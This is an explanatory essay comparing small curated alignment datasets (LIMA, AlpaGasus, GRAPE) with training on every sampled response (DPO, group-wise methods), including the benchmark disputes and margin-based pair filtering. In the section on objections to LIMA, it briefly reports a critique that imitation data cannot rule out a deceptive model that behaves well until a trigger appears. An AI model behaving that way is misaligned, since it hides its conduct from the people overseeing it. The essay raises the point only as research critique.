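# Small curated datasets or every generated response: how much data aligning a language model needs

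## The two views and the training methods they concern

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. A model that has only been pretrained just continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further to answer requests usefully and decline the ones it should decline. This later training is called alignment, and it uses far less data than pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much data alignment needs and what kind.

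One view holds that a small, carefully chosen dataset trains a better model than a large one. In the best-known example, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a large model on 1,000 curated examples. This view rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to answer in. The other view, more a working practice than a doctrine, is to sample many responses to every prompt, score them, and train on all of them, including the bad ones. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) object that most preference methods use only one good and one bad response per prompt, and so waste what the model could have learned from the others. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they are mostly about different quantities. Knowing how the training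 methods work and where each one discards data helps show which quantities these are.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to reproduce example responses to prompts. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the response $y$ after the prompt $x$, SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples. This makes each example response more probable, token by token.

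Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate every response in the dataset and has no way to mark a response as bad. Developers can only leave poor responses out before training starts, so the quality of the dataset depends entirely on the person or program that filters it.

### Preference pairs and reward models

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves. A preference pair records such a judgment as two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the better response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the worse one (the loser).

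From many such pairs developers can train a reward model, a model that scores how good a response is. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. If one scores 2 points higher, it wins about 88% of the time. The formula depends only on the margin, which is the difference in score between the better and the worse response, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the probabilities. Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible.

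In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores new responses, called rollouts, while the language model trains to score higher. A reward model can also rank large numbers of responses quickly, and much of the data selection in this field consists of keeping the responses that a reward model ranks highest.

Preference pairs usually come from a larger set of responses. As *Beyond Pairs* (2026) describes, builders of preference data commonly sample several responses to each prompt and rank them by human judgment, by running the code in the answer, or by some rule of thumb. They then choose two responses to form a pair, commonly either the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring or one good and one bad response at random. Both methods discard the middle of the ranking, and the finished dataset has no record of it.

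### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from RLHF's goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The ideal solution has a known form, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

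Turned around, this formula gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, the rescaling factor, because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt and nobody can afford to compute it. But it depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so in the difference between their rewards it cancels. What remains is a score that the model in training implies for each response, its implicit reward:

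$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting the difference between two such scores into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

From the inside out:

- The fraction inside $\hat r$ compares the model in training with its frozen reference. It exceeds 1 when training has made that response more probable. Its logarithm, times $\beta$, scores the response without any separate reward model.
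- The subtraction gives an implicit margin, the better response's score minus the worse one's.
- The logistic function turns this margin into the probability that the better response wins, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.
- The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs in the dataset.

Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaled by a weight of $\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$. Initially the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.12 when the implicit reward of $y_w$ is 2 points higher than that of $y_l$, and rises to about 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. DPO therefore makes larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks contrary to their labels. This is sensible when the labels are right, but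 a wrong label can cause a large update in the wrong direction, which is one reason people want to filter pairs before training.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while the better response becomes less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. This matters whenever training includes bad answers. A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the better response, which raises its probability.

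The DPO loss takes exactly two responses at a time, so a dataset with eight responses per prompt has to be reduced or split into pairs before training. Any discarding happens during this preparation, not in the loss itself. DPO also cannot use a lone response to a prompt, because the loss depends on the difference between two responses.

### Rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning means sampling several responses to each prompt, keeping only the good ones and fine-tuning on them. Many authors call it rejection sampling, after an older technique in statistics. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes four steps: choose the prompts and a reward model, generate several responses to each prompt, score and rank them, and run ordinary SFT on the top ones. Lambert adds that the method is among the most widely used in the field and among the least documented.

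In one set-up, from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), each round takes 2,048 prompts, generates 32 responses to each, and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Of the 65,536 responses, 63,488 are never used for training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta likewise kept only the best-scoring of several samples per prompt for its chat models, although later rounds also reused top samples from earlier ones. Other versions keep every response that passes some test, such as every correct solution to a mathematics problem. All of these versions use the bad answers to show which answers are better, but never train the model on them.

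This kind of sampling usually produces on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the model being trained. Meta, however, sampled only from its largest model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the results, so the data was not on-policy for the smaller models.

### Which prompts, and how many responses to each

A training subset comes from a data pool, the full collection of prompts and the responses to each. A developer can shrink the pool by dropping some prompts along with all their responses, or by keeping every prompt and dropping some of the responses. These are separate decisions, but the phrase "how much data" does not distinguish them.

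Lambert has a small example in which a single change of rule moves from one decision to the other. Five prompts have four scored responses each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

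Keeping the best response to each prompt leaves five responses, one per row. The five best responses overall include two from prompt 3 (0.9 and 0.7) and none from prompt 5, whose best response scored only 0.6. If prompt 5 was a hard question, the model loses its only training example of that kind of question.

"Less is more" claims mostly concern which prompts to include. The LIMA training set has one response to each prompt, so the question of how many responses to use per prompt does not arise. The same idea later spread from example responses to preference data, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) observes that LIMA-style results have encouraged researchers to look for ways of selecting that data. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) start with datasets of response pairs and keep the 10% with the clearest margins. Dropping a pair from these datasets generally means dropping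 its prompt too. "Use everything" claims are mostly about the responses to each prompt. Leng and colleagues keep the prompts fixed and examine what happens when training covers more of the responses to each.

Nothing stops a developer from accepting both. One could pick 1,000 excellent prompts, sample eight responses to each, and train on all 8,000.

The views do conflict in two places. The first is over how many responses to keep for each prompt. A dataset builder who keeps only the best and worst of eight responses drops six that a follower of group-wise training, which compares many responses to a prompt at once, would have used. The second is over whether to filter pairs that the model has just generated. Deng and colleagues also apply their method in rounds. In each round, the current model writes five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, a reward model picks the widest-margin pair for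 each prompt, and the filter keeps 5,000 of those pairs. This leaves 10,000 of the original 100,000 responses. The developer has already generated and scored all 100,000, and all are on-policy, so an advocate of using everything would consider the other 90,000 wasted. Deng and colleagues answer that many of the dropped pairs were ambiguous, so a second reward model might well have ranked them the other way.

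Preparing the data can also discard information less visibly, while keeping every response. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the making of alignment data into generating responses, judging them, and turning the judgments into a form that training can use, such as single scores, pairs or groups. This loss can happen in the last step. In their experiments with a fixed dataset, Leng and colleagues sort responses into a good set and a bad set by score and then throw the scores away, so the best response and the fourth best count the same from then on.

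### One pool, counted five ways

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and samples 8 responses to each, for a pool of 80,000 responses. The 8 responses to a prompt are its response group. Suppose also that 4 responses in every group are good and 4 are bad.

| What the developer keeps | Prompts left | Responses left | Share of the pool | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curated set of 1,000 examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.25% | 1,000 responses to imitate |
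| The best response to each prompt | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12.5% | 10,000 responses to imitate |
| The best and the worst response to each prompt | 10,000 | 20,000 | 25% | 10,000 pairs |
| The clearest tenth of those pairs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% | 1,000 pairs |
| Everything, with group-wise training | 10,000 | 80,000 | 100% | 160,000 good-bad pairs |

The first line is not strictly accurate, because the LIMA examples came from web forums and human authors rather than from a model's samples. To get the count, we can imagine a curator who picks 1,000 prompts and one response to each.

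The last line comes from matching each of the 4 good responses with each of the 4 bad ones, which gives 16 pairs per prompt. A group of $G$ responses, half of them good, yields $G^2/4$ such pairs. The figure of 160,000 overstates the amount of data, because the pairs reuse the same 80,000 responses, each of which appears in four pairs. Eight responses can form 28 pairs, but the other 12 match good with good or bad with bad, and these are no use for training with a method that has only two grades. The yield also depends on the split. One good response and seven bad ones make 7 pairs, while eight bad ones make none, so a prompt that is far too hard for the model supplies no comparisons, even if the developer meant to use every response.

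The last line has eighty times as many responses as the first, because it has ten times as many prompts and eight times as many responses to each. An experiment comparing these two schemes could not separate the effects of the two increases, and the training method would also have changed from imitation to comparison. Comparing the second line with the last is a little cleaner, because the prompts stay fixed. So is comparing the third with the fourth, where only the choice of prompts changes.

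The two views disagree on five questions. Does alignment training teach a model only the style of a good answer, or does it also add abilities that pretraining left out? Does a carefully selected subset train a better model than a random subset of the same size? Can a model learn something useful from wrong answers, or do they mostly add noise and teach mistakes? When can a small set train a better model than the whole pool it came from? Does safe behaviour need more examples than helpfulness does, or different ones?

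## The case for a small, carefully chosen set of examples

The argument for small datasets starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis. In Zhou and colleagues' words, alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can continue a question in many ways, such as a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a helpful reply. On this view, the model can already produce the helpful reply, and alignment only has to make it the usual one.

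Zhou and colleagues reason that if alignment is mostly about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model. Their experiments test this corollary, which could be true even if the hypothesis about style were false. For example, a small set might work because each example teaches the model a great deal. Zhou and colleagues also write that one could "sufficiently" tune a model this way but don't define what counts as sufficient, which became a point of dispute.

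### The thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted responses that share one style, that of a helpful assistant, and prompts that differ as much as possible. They drew on six sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, writing prompts | 150 | 274 |
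| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the authors | 200 | 334 |

LIMA took highly rated questions from across the communities of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's posts. It kept the top answer to each question if that answer had a score of at least 10. An automatic filter then removed answers under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. For examples from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, LIMA used the title as the prompt and the article as the response. Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so the stories from there were chosen by hand. The 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, cover jobs such as summarising and paraphrasing. The 200 prompts written for the dataset include 13 toxic or malicious ones, paired with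 full or partial refusals.

"Carefully chosen" therefore means different things in different rows. Simple rules picked the 400 Stack Exchange answers, while the authors wrote 200 others themselves and tried to keep the tone consistent. The 200 wikiHow articles make up more than half of all the response text.

The LIMA paper ran SFT on the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model. Training made 15 passes over the data, and the paper kept a version from between the fifth and tenth passes. Developers often stop training when a model starts getting worse at predicting text it has not seen. LIMA's predictions got worse while its answers were still improving, so the paper chose the stopping point by hand, using 50 prompts that had been set aside.

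### The comparison on 300 prompts

The test set had 230 prompts from a second group of authors and 70 from Reddit. Each model wrote one answer to each prompt. Crowd workers then saw LIMA's answer next to a rival's and marked one as significantly better, or neither. One rival, Alpaca 65B, was the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The other four were commercial systems as they stood in April 2023. A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, lists the shares of wins and losses, and the ties follow by subtraction:

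| LIMA against | LIMA better | Neither | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that LIMA's answers were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure combines 18% wins and 25% ties, and a tie meant only that the worker thought neither answer was significantly better. Workers preferred GPT-4's answer more than three times as often as LIMA's.

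All five rivals are long obsolete, so the results matter now for what they imply about the method. The comparison with Alpaca is the most useful for this, because both models started from the same pretrained LLaMA. LIMA won about twice as often as it lost, with a fiftieth as many training examples. The commercial systems differed from LIMA in pretraining and training method as well as in data, so wins and losses against them cannot be attributed to the 1,000 examples.

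The LIMA paper also graded 50 of the model's answers on their own, without comparing them to another model's. It rated half of them excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of those prompts resembled something in the training set, so the paper also graded answers to 20 prompts that did not, such as a request for a stand-up routine. It rated 45% of these answers excellent and 20% as failures. This suggests that the assistant style carried over to unfamiliar tasks, though 20 answers is a very small sample.

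### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. They used a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and usually 2,000 training examples, because training the smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade them for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

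Quality mattered, as a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about 0.5 points higher than one trained on the same number of unfiltered answers. Variety seemed to matter too, because filtered Stack Exchange data also beat wikiHow data, where the responses are good but every prompt is a how-to question. The paper acknowledges that the two sites may differ in other ways. An obvious difference is length, since the wikiHow responses are more than three times as long.

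The amount of data appeared to make almost no difference. The score stayed flat as the filtered Stack Exchange set grew, by repeated doubling, to 16 times its original size.

This plateau supports a much narrower claim than the slogan "less is more". Every added example came from the same source and had passed the same filter, so the larger sets held more examples but no new kinds of prompt. The experiment did not test whether a set 16 times as large, drawn from 16 times as many kinds of task, would have trained a better model. Zhou and colleagues themselves limit their claim to diminishing returns when quantity grows without variety.

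The plateau also depends on a single automatic judge, ChatGPT. Its rubric reserved a score of 6 for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists and gave 5 to an insightful but poorly organised answer, so an answer could gain a point by changing its layout. If the extra examples had made the model a little more accurate without changing how its answers looked, the score might well not have shown it. The Stack Exchange filter favours long answers and keeps their lists, so some of the half-point gain from filtering may also come from layout.

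The best evidence for the paper's hypothesis comes from a smaller experiment on conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples are all single questions and answers. The model did surprisingly well in ten live conversations, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained again from the pretrained model. Excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, which suggests that most of the ability was already there. In a similar informal test, adding six examples with strict layout requirements helped LIMA write kinds of text that were absent from its training data, such as a marketing plan with prescribed headings.

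These results also show that the 1,000 examples, though good and varied, left out a kind of prompt that users send all the time. Adding a few examples of that kind fixed the gap. An experiment that only added more Stack Exchange answers could not have revealed this.

### Objections to LIMA's evaluation

*MetaAI*, the forum post with the list of wins and losses, calls the paper "straightforwardly misleading". Its main criticism is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Users care whether a chatbot's code works and its facts are right, and crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to either. The post also objects to counting ties as successes. After dividing the ties with a simple statistical model, it gives LIMA a win rate of 29% against GPT-4, 34% against Claude and 64% against Alpaca. It also criticizes the safety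 check because Zhou and colleagues tested only LIMA and wrote most of the prompts themselves.

The post's last objection, a theoretical one, is that a small set of good answers could come from either a helpful speaker or a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears. Training a model to imitate the set therefore cannot determine which kind of speaker it becomes. One commenter pointed out that the hypothesis does not include a claim that bad responses would be eliminated. The post's author replied that the objection was aimed at the corollary, and conceded that Zhou and colleagues might have had a low standard in mind when they wrote "sufficiently".

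In the best reply in the thread, a commenter calls the critique "a bit overstated" and argues that human evaluation is probably better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly made. GPT-4 was also the best model anyone could use at the time, so competing with it at all was a much harder test than beating models of similar cost. Another commenter adds that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training was unlikely to improve.

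The last point is a good one, and it helps Zhou and colleagues more than the commenter may have intended. If alignment teaches only style, MMLU scores should barely move, so a flat result would have supported the hypothesis, which was a reason to run the test. The point about GPT-4 is weaker. It shows that LIMA was a decent chatbot for its day, but GPT-4's lead could have come from better pretraining or better alignment, and we can't tell which from the comparison.

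In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the missing benchmarks a few months later. They fine-tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, either on LIMA's data or on general instruction sets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples. The models trained on LIMA's data did better when GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, but worse on a suite of 34 standard benchmarks.

This supports the critique less than it first appears to. Jha and colleagues then trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the large instruction sets. These models matched those trained on the full sets on the benchmarks but did poorly when GPT-4 was the judge. So a small set was enough for either test, as long as its examples resembled the test. The instruction sets, like the benchmarks, consist largely of trivia-like questions with short answers, while LIMA's examples have answers of several paragraphs. A mixture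 of 1,000 examples of each kind did well on both tests. These results fit the corollary fairly well, since the models seem to have needed only a brief introduction to each format. However, a small set's success on one kind of test does not predict its result on the other.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) contradicts the case for small datasets more directly. It scored versions of the pretrained Llama 3 8B model, which different teams had fine-tuned on different public datasets, on 19 benchmarks with known correct answers. Dataset size predicted the scores better than curation method did. On a logarithmic scale, size accounted for 93% of the variation in world knowledge, 85% in instruction following and 76% in safety, but only 28% on Arena-Hard, the one test in the comparison that a language model marked.

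Large public datasets usually cover more kinds of prompt than small ones, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of size from that of variety. Feuer and colleagues name variety as the other strong predictor. Narrow datasets did worse than broad ones even in their own subject, although the margin could be thin. A mathematics set of 860,000 examples scored 13.0 on mathematics, against 13.8 for the best broad model. Both results fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that adding more of the same kind of example helps little. The two papers disagree over whether 1,000 examples can contain enough variety, and these figures suggest that 1,000 is too few for tests with right answers.

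### Selection by a model

Zhou and colleagues name the effort of writing and choosing examples as the main limitation of their approach. Researchers later put the same effort into datasets for mathematical reasoning, such as LIMO and s1. Others tried to automate the selection of examples.

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to select from the 52,002 examples behind Alpaca, many of which contain wrong or irrelevant responses. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, using the same training procedure as Alpaca.

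On each of four test sets, GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained on the selected examples to those of models trained on all 52,002. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, to offset its tendency to favour an answer for its position. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the selected examples won on 63 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

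Benchmarks give a more modest picture. These are the 7B scores:

| Benchmark | 9,229 random examples | 9,229 selected examples | All 52,002 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

Models trained on the selected set score higher on all four benchmarks than models trained on a random set of the same size. They score less than a point higher than models trained on the full set on three benchmarks and two points lower on MMLU, and the 13B models show the same pattern. That is a good result for a sixth of the training time, but the wide margins appear only where someone judges open-ended answers.

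When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 of the selected examples, the largest set gave the best results on every test, and it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca data. So more data helped when all of it was good, and the gain from selection came from removing bad examples. When they lowered the filter's threshold to 4.0 and kept 39,000 examples, the resulting model beat the original Alpaca model on two test sets and showed no advantage on the other two.

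Another weakness of the filter was that it scored each example alone, without accounting for the balance of the whole set. It cut programming examples from 718 to 85, a larger share than it cut overall, and the resulting model showed no advantage in writing code. A human curator aiming for variety, as Zhou and colleagues were, would probably have noticed the loss.

### The thousand longest responses

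Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tried a rule that needs no judgment of quality at all. They took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them, and compared the result with models trained on LIMA's data, on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT's model rated highest, and on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 judged the answers:

| The 1,000 longest against | Win | Tie | Loss |
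|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |

The result held with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and with Mistral-7B as the model. The exception was Llama-2-13B, on which LIMA's data won 44.3% to 36.2%.

Most of the 1,000 longest responses were rated only 3.5, so Chen and colleagues' threshold of 4.5 would have excluded them. This complicates the case for selecting examples by score. Either the accuracy ratings don't capture what makes an example useful, or the judges favor long answers regardless of quality.

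There is good reason to doubt AI judges, because their scores can depend more on style than on accuracy. Feuer and colleagues took one model's answers to the Arena-Hard questions, altered them, and had an AI judge score them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible without changing the facts lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

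Zhao and colleagues considered whether longer answers explained their model's wins. LIMA's training responses average 531 tokens and theirs 257, yet the two models wrote answers of similar length, so length cannot explain the win over LIMA. It can explain more of the other wins. In one test they used prompts to bring the answers of the Mistral models to similar lengths. With this control, the model trained on long responses beat the AlpaGasus model by 45.4% to 32.0%, compared with 67.4% to 14.5% without it. Its lead over the model trained on all of Alpaca fell from 69 percentage points to 33. Some of that drop may come from the prompts themselves, since telling a model to answer in as few words as possible can make its answer worse, but a large part of the original margin seems to have come from length.

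Human evaluators told to ignore length also preferred the model trained on the longest responses, choosing it over the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report no human comparison with LIMA or AlpaGasus.

LIMA beat Alpaca with less training data, but the difference in size is much smaller when measured in tokens than in examples. Alpaca has 52 times as many examples, but its responses average 51 tokens, about a tenth of LIMA's average, so it has only about five times as much response text. The token count matters because SFT learns from each token of a response.

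Zhao and colleagues then had ChatGPT's model critique and rewrite the 1,000 long responses, telling it to keep the content and improve the detail, structure and wording. Training on the rewritten responses instead of the originals raised the win rate from 3.16% to 6.00% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training on LIMA's data gave 2.74%. Presentation alone seems to have affected the score more than the choice among the three sets of 1,000 did, at least when an AI model was the judge.

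They also ran factual benchmarks, where LIMA's data did better than Jha and colleagues' findings would suggest. It raised Llama-2-7B's average over four tests from 53.1 to 55.9, while the full Alpaca dataset raised it only to 53.3. Most of LIMA's gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 46.6 to 46.7, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

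### Responses that fit the model

Zhao and colleagues end by saying that it is still uncertain what makes a fine-tuning set good. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, suggest that the answer depends on the model. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each prompt from different sources and keeps the one that the model about to be trained already finds most probable:

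$$y_i^{*} = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \mathcal{R}_i} \; \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the collection of responses to prompt $x_i$, and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT follows. Like LIMA, the method relies on pretraining. If most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, fine-tuning on unfamiliar text risks damaging that ability, and a familiar response does less harm. The selection takes little compute, because it needs only one forward pass per candidate. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so without a correction for length the rule would favour short answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rule favours long ones.

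In their first experiment, on coding, mathematics and logic, Zhang and colleagues removed incorrect responses before applying GRAPE, so it chose only among correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 across the benchmarks with GRAPE's choices. It averaged 38.8 with responses from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 31.7 with three times as many responses picked at random. The extra correct answers hurt this model's performance, but tripling the data made no difference to Mistral-7B's average.

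The second experiment used existing public data, with 350,400 prompts and about 1.03 million responses. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One random response per prompt | 350,400 | 32.8 |
| Every response to these prompts | 1.03 million | 34.2 |
| All available data, including other prompts | 1.58 million | 33.2 |
| GRAPE's choice for each prompt | 350,400 | 35.9 |

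GRAPE beat a set 4.5 times as large. More than half of its lead over training on every response comes from AlpacaEval, which counts twice in the average and depends on an AI judge. The two approaches tied on MATH, a set of competition problems. The first two rows also give some support to the opposing view, since keeping every response was better than keeping one at random for Llama and Mistral, though not for Qwen2.5-7B.

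GRAPE is often a better method than LIMA's for someone who already has a large pool, but it doesn't support the idea that 1,000 prompts are enough. It keeps every prompt and discards only responses, which leaves 350 times as many examples as LIMA had.

Fitting the data to the model also stops helping when a developer trains the model on its own writing. Zhang and colleagues tested this with solutions from a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, which should have fitted it very closely. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell to 29.4, from 36.8 with the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

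## The case for keeping only the clearest preference pairs

LIMA's case for training on a small set of example answers is that a model has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining. Researchers who extended the slogan "less is more" to preference pairs needed a new argument, which is mostly that the pairs' labels are often wrong or close to arbitrary.

Most experiments on this question use UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs with scores from GPT-4. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the two scores differ by less than one point in about half of these pairs. UltraFeedback also includes ratings for separate aspects of each response. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that these ratings conflict with the overall preference in nearly 30% of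 cases. They then selected the pairs on which the aspects agree most. Training with DPO on these pairs, 30% of the data, worked better than training on all of it.

### Why label noise weakens what a model learns

Deng and colleagues give the fullest theoretical argument for keeping wide-margin pairs. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^* \rangle$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\omega^*$ holds the correct weights. Whoever labels a pair works from the true margin plus a random error $\zeta$:

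$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle + \zeta\big)$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Without the error, the better response would win 88% of the time. With it, the better response wins 98% of the time when the error is +2 and 50% when it is −2, for an average of 74%. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a margin of about 1.05, roughly half the true one.

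This happens because the logistic curve flattens towards the top. An error that widens the margin therefore adds less certainty than an equal error in the other direction takes away. To fit the smaller margins, training has to produce smaller weights, an effect that Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. If the errors are large enough to hide the true margin, the labels become random and weights of zero fit them as well as any others. In DPO the implicit reward takes the place of $r$, so a model trained on noisy labels separates good responses from bad ones less sharply than it should.

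Wide-margin pairs offset the shrinkage in two ways. First, noise affects them less. With a true margin of 6 and the same errors of 2 in either direction, the fitted margin would be about 4.7, or 78% of the true value instead of 53%. Second, the filter can measure only the noisy margin, so positive errors are overrepresented among the pairs that pass it. The labels on these pairs are more one-sided than the true preferences, which inflates the weights.

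The second effect is a bias that helps only because it opposes the first, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the two cancel. Deng and colleagues also point out that if some set of weights ranks every selected pair correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. The theory gives a reason to expect that some filtering will help, but it doesn't show how much is best.

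### How BeeS scores a pair

Deng and colleagues used this theory to build BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), a method with three steps.

1. **Train a small model.** They run DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama with 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. A small model is good enough for this because the implicit margins of 1B and 3B models turned out to correlate strongly.
2. **Compute two margins for every pair.** An existing reward model supplies the external margin. The implicit margin comes from comparing the small model's probabilities before and after its DPO training.
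3. **Combine the margins.** A linear rule turns each margin into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the label is right, and a Bayesian formula merges the two.

The second step uses two sources because they often disagree. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had external margins of every size, including strongly negative ones. The linear rule in the third step is

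$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}$$

where clipping replaces any margin below $L$ with $L$ and any margin above $U$ with $U$. The lower limit is −2, and the upper limit depends on the largest margins in the dataset. If the upper limit were 8 for both sources, an external margin of 6 would give 0.8 and an implicit margin of 4 would give 0.6. The formula for $K$ sources is

$$P = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i + \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - p_i)}$$

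which for these two gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.86$$

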